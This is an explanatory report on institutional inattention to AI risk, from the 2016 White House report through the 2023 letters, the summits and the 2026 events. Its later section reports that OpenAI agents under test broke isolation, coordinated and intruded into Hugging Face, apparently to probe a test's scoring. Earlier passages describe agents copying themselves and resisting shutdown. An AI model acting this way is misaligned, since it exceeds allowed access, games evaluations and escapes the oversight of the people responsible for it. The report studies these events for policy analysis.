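# Institutional inattention to AI risk: why governments, businesses and universities have been slow to act on expert warnings

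## What does it mean for an institution to neglect AI risk?

A government, business or university neglects artificial intelligence (AI) risk when it gives the dangers of advanced AI less time, staff, money or priority than its own goals and the available evidence would justify. AI researchers have warned of these dangers since the 2010s, and more urgently since 2023. In *The AI Tipping Point*, Perrigo (2026) also reported alarm among researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies that train the most capable models. Critics accuse institutions of ignoring the warnings, while others reply that institutions have weighed them and found them weak. This dispute is hard to settle when people mean different things by "neglect".

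### The dangers in question

AI risk is the possibility of large-scale harm from advanced AI, and it takes three forms. Misuse is intentional harm, as when a criminal gang uses an AI system to find flaws in a hospital network and break in. In one competition, an AI agent (a system that acts with little human supervision) found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment with an advisory panel from more than 30 countries and international bodies. Accident is unintentional harm, as when an agent that maintains a payment system installs faulty code and payments stop across a country. Loss of control means that AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer reliably correct or stop them. For example, an agent might copy itself to servers that its developer cannot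 reach and keep working after the developer tries to shut it down.

Bengio and colleagues classify both accidents and loss of control as "malfunctions". Based on evidence published before December 2025, they judged that AI systems still lacked the capabilities to escape human control but were improving in relevant ways. That judgement predates the incidents of AI models "going rogue". Senator Josh Hawley demanded answers from OpenAI about those incidents in September 2026, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Everyday harms such as biased decisions are separate from AI risk, but they compete with it for the same officials' time.

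Many of the gravest warnings concern superintelligence, which is AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work. A UK lawmaker quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons called it an entity "capable of improving itself, replicating itself and resisting attempts to shut it down". This description adds a prediction about how such a system would behave. A sceptic can reject that prediction and still accept the definition, because great ability does not by itself make a system resist shutdown.

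In recursive self-improvement, AI systems design better AI systems with less and less human involvement. Each generation would make the next quicker to produce, so progress could speed up as people became less involved. The computer scientist Jeff Clune said in *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks*, a University of Oxford press release from May 2024, that AI was already accelerating AI development. Bengio and colleagues write that progress to 2030 could plausibly slow down, follow current trends or accelerate dramatically.

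Speed matters here because institutions can take longer to act on AI than companies take to release new models. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury et al., 2026) found that several US federal measures on AI took over a year to go from proposal to enactment, including one that took 664 days. By comparison, OpenAI released GPT-5.1 less than 100 days after GPT-5.

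### Four meanings of "not taking it seriously"

People who say that an institution does not take AI risk seriously may mean any of four different problems, and solving one often does not help with another.

Perhaps the people in charge have never heard the warning, in which case the remedy is simply to tell them. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez describes meeting members of the UK's legislatures between late 2024 and May 2025 on behalf of ControlAI, which campaigns for regulation of the most advanced AI. By her account, 80–85% of them were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly through occasional use of chatbots for small tasks. This figure is only an informed impression, and a campaigner has reasons to think that briefings are necessary.

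Other officials have heard the warning and rank it low. One parliamentarian told García Martínez's team that a company's board would stop any system that posed unacceptable risks, since that is what boards are for. Repeating the warning to this person would achieve little, but evidence about how well boards restrain companies might help. Whole agencies also rank risks through their mandates. According to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), the Korea AI Safety Institute's remit includes loss of control, while the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation works mainly on risks such as cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. A critic who wants the American centre to study loss of control has to persuade whoever sets its priorities.

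An institution can also rank the danger high and do nothing about it. One in three of the lawmakers García Martínez met agreed to publicly support a campaign that describes AI as an extinction risk. Fortune (2026) reported that by July 2026 more than 125 UK lawmakers backed a call for the government to recognise superintelligence as a threat to national and global security. But an endorsement has no legal force, and a parliament with many worried members can still pass no law. Lawmakers who already agree need a majority and a minister willing to give a bill parliamentary time, rather than more information.

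Some institutions act, but ineffectively. Hung and colleagues describe federal documents that order officials to draw up a roadmap for dealing with security weaknesses in AI systems but set no criteria for assessing the result. They also found calls for departments to coordinate that put no department in charge. The people involved are neither ignorant nor idle, so the remedy is better design: a standard to meet, an office responsible for meeting it, and staff who can tell whether it has done so.

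The management scholars Michael Watkins and Max Bazerman have drawn similar distinctions. In their scheme, as summarised by West in *Best In Brief*, leaders prevent a foreseeable disaster by recognition, prioritisation and mobilisation. These stages correspond to the first three complaints, and failure at any one is enough to let the disaster happen. The stages are harder to separate in practice. Bazerman told the Harvard Gazette (2014) that people who fail to respond to a troubling sign are often somewhere between not noticing it and noticing it without acting. A busy person half-sees something unwelcome, does not know how to interpret it, and does not look further, so offering a briefing will not help if that person would rather not attend.

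### How to tell neglect from disagreement

An institution that does little about AI risk is not necessarily neglecting it. McConnell and 't Hart (2019), in *Inaction and public policy*, define policy inaction as non-intervention in an issue that falls, at least potentially, within a body's jurisdiction, where other plausible interventions were open to it. They distinguish five types:

- *Calculated* inaction is a deliberate decision not to act, or not yet, for instance to wait for more evidence.
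- *Ideological* inaction follows from a conviction, such as that markets will solve the problem better than the state.
- *Imposed* inaction occurs when opponents have the power to block a measure.
- *Reluctant* inaction occurs when no suitable tools or resources exist.
- *Inadvertent* inaction comes from overload and institutional blind spots, so that the alternatives never come into view.

Inaction is plainly inattention only when it is inadvertent. An official who deliberately waits, or who trusts the market, disagrees with the critics, while an official blocked by opponents may agree with them entirely. McConnell and 't Hart see no reason in principle to prefer action to inaction, and they caution that the motive in a given case is often open to dispute. Even a blind spot can be sensible for an organisation that cannot watch everything.

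An institution is inattentive to AI risk only if it does less about the risk than its own stated beliefs and goals imply. This test is fairer than guessing at motives. Bengio and colleagues write that a clear understanding of the risks would let institutions act "in proportion to their severity and likelihood". For example, a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of a million deaths carries the same expected loss as a certainty of a thousand deaths a year. An agency that accepts both figures but spends heavily on the certain deaths and nothing on the possible catastrophe should explain why. It may have a good reason, since effort is worthwhile only if it reduces the danger, and nobody may yet know how to reduce the rarer one.

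Suppose a ministry's risk register rates loss of control of AI as serious as pandemic influenza, but the ministry has sixty officials working on influenza and one, part-time, on AI. If its files show that it considered adding staff and concluded that they could do nothing useful until better tests existed, it has made a judgement, possibly a bad one. If nobody raised the question, it has neglected the risk. A ministry that examined the evidence and rated the danger as negligible would not be neglecting it, even with no staff assigned, so critics would have to dispute the rating rather than the staffing.

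Senior UK officials have publicly warned about AI risk. Peter Kyle, as science secretary, told the Munich Security Conference in 2025 that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic" and "must be avoided at all costs" (quoted in García Martínez). The House of Lords Library records a warning from the head of MI5, the domestic security service, about autonomous AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control". But a risk register or a budget is a better guide to what a government believes than a speech. The UK does run an AI Security Institute, so a fair test of neglect is whether the institute's size and powers match Kyle's language.

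An institution could escape this test by never forming a view of the risk, so its goals must also count. A security ministry, for example, exists to find out what threatens the country, and that purpose alone obliges it to look into a catastrophic threat reported by well-placed experts. Doing so takes little time, as García Martínez's briefings lasted 45 minutes.

### What attention consists of, and how to measure it

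An institution's attention is its time, staff, money and authority. Even well-meaning institutions are short of time and staff. García Martínez reports that a UK member of parliament typically has three to five staff, many of whom deal mainly with constituents' problems, and that some members of the House of Lords have none. The press release from the University of Oxford compared the US AI Safety Institute's annual budget of $10 million in 2024 with the $6.7 billion of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which is 670 times as much. The comparison is loose, because the FDA regulates whole industries of food and medicine and nobody knows what the right ratio would be. A small regulator with the authority to halt a release may matter more than a large institute that can only ask companies for access to their models.

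Neglect of AI risk is laborious to measure, so researchers often count words instead. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, searched 1.5 million speeches in 33 national parliaments for terms connected with AI and automation. The share of speeches with such terms rose from 1.06% in 2023 to 1.70% in the first four months of 2026. This increase does not necessarily show more concern about AI risk, because talk of jobs, skills and productivity accounted for about three-fifths of it. The share of these speeches that concerned work rose from 18.0% to 33.8%. Of the responses that speakers proposed in the debates on work, 55.2% were for promoting and investing in AI, and 21.8% were for regulating or restricting it.

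Adding a word such as "threat" to the search does not make the method reliable. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) gives the example of a news article that matched both "threat" and "artificial intelligence". The threats were government actions against universities, and AI came up only because the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had mentioned its beneficial use. Someone has to read the text, or have a machine classify it by meaning.

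Hung and colleagues used a language model to sort 684 US federal documents on AI, from January 2020 to January 2026, by the risks each one addresses. A passing reference of a few sentences counted as a mention, while detailed treatment required explicit measures with clear procedures, usually a paragraph or more.

| Risk | Documents with at least a mention | Documents with detailed treatment |
|---|---|---|
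| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 332 | 73 |
| Unreliable or inadequate AI systems | 261 | 71 |
| Competitive races that lead to unsafe AI | 251 | 41 |
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 48 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 48 |
| AI that pursues its own goals against human ones | 38 | 10 |

The last row is the closest to loss of control. Under 6% of the documents cover it, and only 1.5% treat it in any detail. Using the total of 684 to measure concern about AI escaping human control would therefore overstate that concern many times over. But the low figure does not establish neglect. The collection mixes proposals with enacted law and gives a narrow bill the same weight as a major executive order. It leaves out general laws that apply to AI without naming it, and may be missing secret documents on national security. Short treatment can also be a deliberate choice to keep rules flexible,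 as Hung and colleagues point out.

Counting meetings has the same weakness, because a legislature could hold hearings on AI every week without spending an hour on loss of control. In the US Senate's "Oversight of AI" hearings of 2023 and 2024, ten of the sixteen participants came from industry, and the discussion put the benefits of AI ahead of its risks, according to *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026). *Regulating AI* (2026) found that committees in the US states raised privacy, misuse, overreliance and job losses, but discussed risks in far less depth than benefits.

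### Two views of the record

Those who think institutions neglect AI risk argue that AI is advancing faster than anyone's ability to control it, and that the worst outcomes would be irreversible. In a 2024 paper announced by the University of Oxford, 25 researchers said that governments' response was not in proportion to the progress many experts expected, and estimated that only 1–3% of AI publications concerned safety.

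People who think AI risk is overstated argue that the evidence for catastrophic scenarios is thin, and that officials with limited budgets are right to put better-documented harms first. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* gives this view some support, as it found only "weak plausibility" for loss-of-control scenarios. But it presents that finding as a baseline for monitoring and warns policymakers not to treat it as an upper limit on the risk.

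## How did governments treat warnings about AI before the summer of 2026?

Officials in Washington had heard the warning about superintelligence by 2016 and published a reasoned answer to it. From 2023 the warnings came more often and from more prominent people, and governments responded with meetings, summits, research institutes and a few binding laws. No government agreed to the largest request, which was to halt the training of more powerful models.

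### The White House report of 2016

Between May and July 2016 the White House science office held five public workshops on AI, including one on safety and control, and collected 161 written comments. Officials published their conclusions that October in the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They gave a fair account of the fear that AI systems might design ever better AI systems until people were "no longer in control of their destiny at best and extinct at worst", but concluded that such concerns "should have little impact on current policy".

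They gave two reasons. The first was that general AI, meaning a system at least as capable as a person across the full range of mental tasks, was decades away. The covering letter called it "very unlikely" within 20 years. They also pointed to earlier predictions that had proved too optimistic. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted in 1957 that a computer would beat people at chess within a decade, and it took four. The second reason was that the government should do almost the same things in the near term whether or not the fears were justified. It should deal with the security, privacy and safety problems that AI already posed, and pay for research on the longer term.

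That argument works only while general AI is far off. Once it may be a few years away, officials who are worried about it want policies that unworried officials do not, such as requiring a company to get a licence before it trains a very large model. The evidence also suggested that general AI might arrive sooner than the covering letter implied. The council cited a survey in which half of the AI researchers put the chance of human-level AI by 2040 at 50% or more. Someone who gives even odds for 2040 would not normally call human-level AI by 2036 very unlikely.

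Still, officials examined the question and gave their reasons, so this was calculated inaction, in McConnell and 't Hart's term, rather than inattention. Much of the profession also agreed with them. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) reproduces many of the comments sent to the White House. In one, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence said that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence, though it also wanted money for a new discipline of AI safety engineering. The Niskanen Center, a think tank, argued that officials should avoid alarming language about a risk that nobody could quantify. Ian Goodfellow, then at OpenAI, wanted public funding before serious problems occurred.

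The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had warned about superintelligence for years, yet even it called the outcome "very promising". The computer scientist Bill Hibbard was more critical. The council had likened AI's promise to that of mobile computing, and in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, Hibbard (2016) suspected that officials knew better but wanted to avoid alarming the public. He was guessing at their motive, and the comments from professional bodies suggest that officials simply believed what most experts told them.

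President Obama said in an interview, quoted by MIRI, that he saw "some prudence in thinking about benchmarks" that would show general intelligence approaching. Researchers at the workshops suggested a few, including a robot that could clean a house as well as a person and a system that could apply what it had learned to an entirely new task. The plan dealt mainly with how to spot such milestones rather than how to respond to them.

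### The letters of 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable model, in March 2023. Eight days later, the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter that called on all AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter said the pause should be public and verifiable, and that governments should impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. It also called for measures that would take longer, including new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities, independent audits, legal liability for harm and public money for safety research. By 5 May the letter had 27,565 signatures, including those of Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Elon Musk.

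At the end of May the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a "global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. InformationWeek's *Tech Leaders Endorse AI 'Extinction' Bombshell Statement* lists Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, among the signatories.

The extinction statement ranked AI risk among global priorities but, unlike the pause letter, did not propose a policy that a government could accept or refuse. This made it much easier to sign, and the head of a frontier developer could endorse it and keep training models. The futurist Daniel Jeffries complained that signing "costs nothing". Geoff Schaefer of the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton thought the statement both accurate and "overly alarmist". Susannah Shattuck of Credo AI, which sells AI governance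 tools, said that even a small chance of enormous harm called for faster work on safety rather than a halt. Officials who took the statement seriously still had to devise a response. The UK government responded the following week by announcing an international summit on AI safety.

### The Senate's hearings and closed forums

Two weeks before the extinction statement, Altman had asked a US Senate subcommittee to regulate his industry and suggested an agency to license the most capable models. In July 2023 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned the same subcommittee that within two or three years AI might enable many more people to carry out a biological attack. The subcommittee's leaders, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, proposed a licensing body that September, but Congress did not create one.

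Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, thought the "traditional approach of committee hearings" could not keep up with AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker*. He and three colleagues from both parties instead arranged off-the-record briefings, including the first classified briefing for the whole Senate solely on AI, and then held nine "AI Insight Forums" in the autumn (Miller, Lennett and Hendrix, 2024, *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap*).

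Schumer (2023) said in *Senator Schumer Opening Statement* that the forum of 6 December was about long-term risks and "preventing doomsday scenarios". He set aside an hour for the risks and an hour for solutions. The guests disagreed about the risks. Bourgon (2023) argued in *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum* that people should expect to lose control of the future to very capable general AI, and that the policies of the past fifty years would not suit such systems. Omaar (2023), writing for a technology policy think tank, said in *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum* that talk of developers "playing God" was misleading. Axios (2023) also named guests from a trade union federation and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

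Afterwards Schumer told reporters that the panellists had been calmer than the public warnings, according to the Washington Examiner's *‘Doomsday’ artificial intelligence*. In *Senator Schumer Closing Statement*, Schumer (2023) said everyone could agree that unchecked AI posed "both immediate and long-term risks". He also said competition among open-source developers, who publish their systems for others to use and modify, could help with safety.

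The result was a 31-page "roadmap" in May 2024, which contained no bill. According to The Washington Times (2024), the senators asked Senate committees to prioritise matters such as protecting children online and testing self-driving vehicles, and to consider banning AI for social scoring, in which an authority rates citizens by their behaviour. IAPP found "minimal calls for explicit guardrails" in the roadmap, alongside a call for at least $32 billion a year for AI innovation. Fortune (2024) judged that the senators had "punted" on regulation after closed-door meetings with more than 170 people. Frazier (2024), in *The Road to Regulating AI*, noted criticism of the roadmap's focus on innovation and lack of detail.

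These senators spent most of a year on the subject. The trouble lay partly in how they chose what to recommend. The Senate AI Working Group set out to list "areas of consensus" that deserved support from both parties. Nearly everybody can agree to spend more on research, but the experts the senators invited disagreed about loss of control, and a search for consensus tends to leave out or water down whatever experts dispute. This approach will always put the least certain risks last, however severe they might be, though a defender of the Senate could reply that a legislature ought not to impose heavy costs on an industry while experts disagree about the danger.

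The senators wanted $32 billion a year for innovation, which was 3,200 times the US AI Safety Institute's budget at the time. The $32 billion was only a request, while the institute's budget was real, and some of the spending on innovation might have gone to safety research. Even so, the gap is large enough to indicate that the senators gave innovation priority over safety.

### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

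The UK government held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed the summit's declaration, which acknowledged that the most capable models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm", intentionally or not. They agreed to cooperate on research and to meet again, but accepted no binding rules. The UK and the US launched the first two national AI safety institutes that month, according to the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI.

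In May 2024, just before the second summit, the 25 researchers who thought governments were doing too little given AI's progress, including Hinton and the late psychologist Daniel Kahneman, published their proposals in the journal *Science*. According to the University of Oxford, they wanted well-funded oversight bodies that could act fast, and mandatory risk assessments instead of voluntary ones. They also wanted developers to produce "safety cases" demonstrating that their systems cannot cause harm, as aircraft makers already do. They said governments should be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable systems and to halt it.

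Their most original request was for rules that take effect automatically when AI reaches a given capability. For example, a law could require a developer to protect a model against theft by foreign intelligence services once the model can break into a well-defended hospital network without human help. Legislators would debate the threshold in advance rather than rush to reach an agreement after a model had crossed it. Sceptics would lose little by voting for such a law, because it would never apply if AI never got that far. This fills the gap that Obama's benchmarks left, although somebody has to measure the capability reliably and have the authority to declare that a model has it.

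At the Seoul summit that month, governments took up the institutional part of this programme. Stanford HAI records that Japan, France, Germany, Italy, Singapore, South Korea, Australia, Canada and the EU pledged to set up their own institutes, and that countries signed a letter of intent to link the institutes in a network. Sixteen AI companies promised to publish thresholds for intolerable risk and to hold back any model whose risk they could not keep below them. The companies thus accepted the automatic trigger, but only as a promise that no regulator could enforce.

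At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries signed a declaration on inclusive and ethical AI, but the US and the UK refused, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The US refusal was largely a retreat from safety. Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The UK government, however, said that the text did too little about national security. The number of signatories had roughly doubled since Bletchley, but the text had moved away from catastrophic risk, so the number is a poor measure of how seriously governments took the danger.

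The same month, the UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and in June the US turned its own into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In October 2025 the institute behind the pause letter went much further, with a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Hinton and Bengio signed, as did Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. No government adopted the ban. In the next two months the Trump administration launched the Genesis Mission, a national programme to speed up science with AI, and issued an order against state AI laws. Neither was a reply to the statement, but both show how far American policy was from supporting a ban.

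India called its February 2026 summit the AI Impact Summit and organised the preparation around seven themes. One was safe and trusted AI, while others dealt with inclusion, skills, science and economic growth.

Over the four summits, safety went from being the subject to being one of several. The summits' titles exaggerate the change, since each host picks its own, and poorer countries had good reason to want to discuss access to AI as well as its dangers. Some of the work begun at Bletchley also continued under other headings. The *International AI Safety Report*, which governments commissioned there, came out in a second edition shortly before the Indian summit. But governments stopped gathering their leaders mainly to discuss catastrophe, and summits are useful chiefly because they get leaders' attention.

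### Laws that followed, and laws that did not

Outside the summits, governments acted on several of the pause letter's longer-term requests. The table gives examples from the two Stanford surveys and the University of Oxford's press release.

| Request in the letter of March 2023 | What governments had done by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| A halt to training models above GPT-4's level | No government imposed one. |
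| Regulators dedicated to AI | The EU set up an AI Office in May 2024, with more than 140 staff. |
| Oversight of highly capable systems | President Biden ordered developers of advanced models to report to the government in 2023. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. |
| Watermarks and other signs of origin | China finalised compulsory labels for AI-generated content in March 2025. |
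| Liability for harm | California's legislature voted to let the state sue over AI-related harm. The governor vetoed the bill in September 2024. |
| Public money for safety research | The UK, the US and other countries paid for safety institutes. |

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in 2021, two years before the open letters, so not all government action was a response to them. The European Parliament passed the act in March 2024. Its rules for general-purpose models, the kind that underlie chatbots, began to apply in August 2025, more than four years after the proposal. Companies whose models pose "systemic risk" must assess and reduce that risk, and the Commission published a voluntary code to help them comply. At the end of 2025, these rules were the closest any large economy had come to a binding response to the warnings.

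California moved faster, on its second attempt. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required safety tests before a company released a frontier model, saying that it imposed excessive standards. Supporters saw the bill as basic accountability, while critics feared that it would stifle development, particularly of models that anyone can download. A panel that Newsom commissioned then warned in June 2025 of "irreversible harms", including biological and nuclear misuse. Exactly a year after the veto, he signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires large developers to disclose their safety protocols, report incidents and protect whistleblowers, but not to pass a safety test. This is a rare case of a government rejecting a measure, consulting experts and passing a new law within a year, though disclosure helps only if somebody reads what the companies disclose and can act on it.

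The US federal government moved away from regulating AI. Biden's order on reporting lasted about 15 months. In July 2025 the Senate removed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI from a spending bill, so states could continue to regulate. In December, however, Trump created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also tied some federal funding to whether states avoided conflicting rules. It is hard to call this inattention. The administration believed that regulation would make the United States lose its lead in AI, and it devoted time, staff and legal effort to acting on that belief. Its critics have to show that the belief is wrong or that it takes too little account of the risk.

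### How much attention, by the numbers

Government interest in AI rose sharply after 2022 by every broad measure. In its 2026 survey, Stanford HAI counted 5 witnesses at AI-related hearings in the US Congress in 2017, 18 in 2022, 131 in 2023 and 102 in 2025. Industry's share of witnesses rose from 13% in the Congress of 2017–18 to 37% in the one that began in 2025, while academia's fell from 26% to 15%. Many of the public warnings had come from academics, so although Congress was hearing more about AI, the mix of witnesses was less likely to repeat those warnings. However, companies know the most about the newest models, and some of their leaders had also given warnings.

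For its 2025 survey, Stanford HAI searched the records of legislatures in 75 countries and territories for "artificial intelligence" and counted each session once, however often the phrase appeared. The total rose from 1,557 in 2023 to 1,889 in 2024, more than nine times the figure for 2016. Spain had the most in 2024, with 314. The total does not measure attention to AI risk, because a passing mention of AI in a hospital scanner counts as much as a debate on loss of control.

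Counts of AI laws and regulations are also an imperfect measure of how governments responded to warnings. US states passed fewer than 10 AI-related laws in 2020 and 150 in 2025, according to a count of laws whose final text includes the phrase "artificial intelligence". The 2025 count gives Montana's Right to Compute Act, which limits the state's power to restrict the use of AI, the same weight as California's AI safety law, SB 53. Federal agencies issued 25 AI-related regulations in 2023, 59 in 2024 and 58 in 2025, and the health department issued the most in 2024.

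None of these series isolates AI risk. Stanford HAI sorts congressional witnesses under twelve subjects, from energy to national security. Catastrophic risk is not one of them, though some witnesses who discussed it were presumably counted under national security (74 witnesses from 2017 to 2025) or general AI governance (113). The count by Hung and colleagues comes closer to measuring attention to AI risk, and the low share of federal documents that mention AI pursuing its own goals suggests that most of the new attention went to other aspects of AI.

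Staff and budgets are harder to inflate, because a government has to take the money from something else. In 2023 the UK gave the taskforce that became its institute an initial £100 million, many times the American institute's $10 million a year, even allowing for the British sum not being annual. In May 2024 the British institute released Inspect, a free toolkit for testing what AI models can do, including how well they act on their own. The EU's AI Office had greater legal powers, but its staff of about 140 in 2024 were spread across five units, with duties ranging from enforcing the rules on general-purpose models to promoting robotics.

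Unlike a speech or a summit, a risk register requires a government to compare dangers with one another. The UK government added AI to its public National Risk Register in August 2023, three months before the Bletchley summit. The register gives each acute risk, such as a pandemic or a coastal flood, a scenario and a score for likelihood and impact. It classed AI as a chronic risk, a long-running challenge described in general terms, so readers could not use the register to compare those dangers with the loss of control over AI that ministers would discuss at Bletchley.

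## What drew governments' attention to AI risk in 2026, and what did they do?

Two events drew governments' attention to AI risk in the summer of 2026. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, wrote online that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Dozens of members of Congress then called for urgent action, and the heads of the largest AI companies asked for regulation. By early December, Congress had not passed a law on the safety of advanced AI.

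### Why some events move governments

The political scientist Thomas Birkland studied earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents to find out why some disasters change policy and others do not. In *After Disaster* (1997), he called an event a "focusing event" if it pushes a problem onto the policy agenda, the short list of problems that officials are seriously working on. Such an event is sudden and fairly rare. It does harm, or reveals that greater harm is possible, and the harm falls on a particular place or community. Officials and the public learn of it at about the same time, so the industry responsible has little time to play it down.

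A focusing event mostly helps people who already want a new law and have a proposal ready. Congress had been arguing about liability for oil spills since the 1970s. The tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground off Alaska in March 1989, and Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in August 1990. Legislators learned little from the spill about how tankers fail, but voters had seen the oil on the beaches, and further delay became hard to defend. Even then the law took 17 months, so the lack of a law five months after the Hugging Face intrusion does not prove the intrusion had no effect.

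Greg Jensen, chief investment officer of the hedge fund Bridgewater, told Bloomberg in September that history suggested nobody would act "until the AI starts killing people", according to Common Dreams, a progressive news site. He compared the moment to February 2020, just before Covid-19 spread around the world.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking ability. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI concluded that its agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August. METR found that about 1,200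 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Its investigators thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring worked.

This was a limited loss of control. The agents acted against OpenAI's intentions, and the company did not find out until a week later, but it could still take steps to contain them.

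The intrusion was a weak focusing event for two reasons. The victim was a technology company, so few voters had reason to feel threatened. The facts also came out in instalments over six weeks, so there was no single day when officials and the public together learned what had happened.

People who work on AI reacted first. By 29 July, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had signed "Pacing the Frontier", according to Euronews' *The people building AI are asking governments to 'decelerate' the industry* (2026). The open letter asked the United States to lead the creation of an international regulator that would deliberately slow AI development. Unlike the 2023 pause letter, which appealed to the laboratories first, this one asked a government to restrain them.

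Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, proposed something more specific, a law requiring every AI developer to post information about its training runs to a public database so that academics, auditors and rival companies could watch for trouble in real time. Common Dreams likened the plan to air traffic control. The plan would suit a case like the July intrusion, in which outsiders waited weeks for the companies' accounts, but developers would object to showing competitors their work.

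Elected politicians did less. Senator Hawley did not demand answers from OpenAI until September, and there was no general alarm in Congress in the weeks after the attack.

### Why a resignation alarmed Congress when an intrusion had not

Coxon had worked at Anthropic for just four months and gave up his shares when he left. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that several people who still worked at Anthropic then backed him in public. One of them, Evan Hubinger, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Another, Samuel Marks, thought it could happen in the next few years. Within three days, dozens of members of Congress had called for action. Most were Democrats, but the Republican Anna Paulina Luna wanted Congress to hold a special session on AI.

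Congress had heard most of Coxon's warning before. Elon Musk said in 2023 that AI could lead to "civilization destruction", and in 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said there was a one-in-four chance of AI's future going "really, really badly", according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Members must have been reacting to who gave the warning, how he gave it, or when.

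Coxon had just given up a stake in one of the world's most valuable companies, so his warning was harder to dismiss as advertising for a powerful product. Sceptics can more easily say that of chief executives, who keep their jobs and shares when they warn of catastrophe. Coxon's post was also easy to understand without explanation, whereas legislators had to know what agents are, how companies test them and why seeking the scoring rules of a test is a bad sign to see why the intrusion mattered.

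Timing probably helped as well. Congress is normally away from Washington in August, which may be why some members said nothing about the intrusion that month. Coxon posted the day after Labor Day, eight weeks before the midterm elections.

Another possibility is that neither event would have been enough alone. The intrusion may have frightened researchers, who then persuaded politicians. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, told Scripps News that the companies "felt like they had this under control" until their agents broke into another firm. He said the intrusion went on for months without their knowledge, which does not fit the dates OpenAI gave, but his main point was its effect on people in the industry. The journalist Stephen Witt wrote in September that such incidents had persuaded him, and many insiders, that the world needed a pause.

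An earlier resignation supports this explanation. Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 with a similar warning and was willing to lose his shares so he could criticise the company freely, yet no comparable alarm followed in Congress. By September 2026, a legislator who doubted Coxon could look up a recent case of AI agents acting against their developer's wishes. The comparison is only suggestive, because by then AI had also become far more capable and voters more hostile to it. Perrigo, in TIME, credited Coxon's resignation with putting AI safety in the spotlight.

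One senior Democrat disagreed with Coxon, telling Solender anonymously that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility.

### What Congress proposed

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed a bill that would make developers build a human-operated "kill switch" into AI systems. Moran said "we need AI to flourish" and called for prudent policymaking, so a legislator could support the bill without sharing Coxon's fears.

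A kill switch helps only if somebody knows when to use it. A switch would probably not have stopped the July attack, because OpenAI did not connect the attack to its agents until a week after it ended. The bill's supporters could reply that a switch is still worth having and that better monitoring would make it more useful.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further, with a plan to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. The ban implies that people would be unable to shut down some dangerous systems after building them, whereas a kill switch depends on their being able to.

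When Solender wrote on 11 September, the House of Representatives was due to sit for only four more days before the election. *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (CBS News, 2026) reported that some House Democrats had asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the recess until Congress passed AI safeguards. Johnson played down his own role and spoke of a "partnership" with AI companies, according to *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026). The bill he brought to the floor was about data centres, the large computing facilities that run AI. Scripps News summed up the week as one in which the House voted on the costs of data centres while AI regulation stalled.

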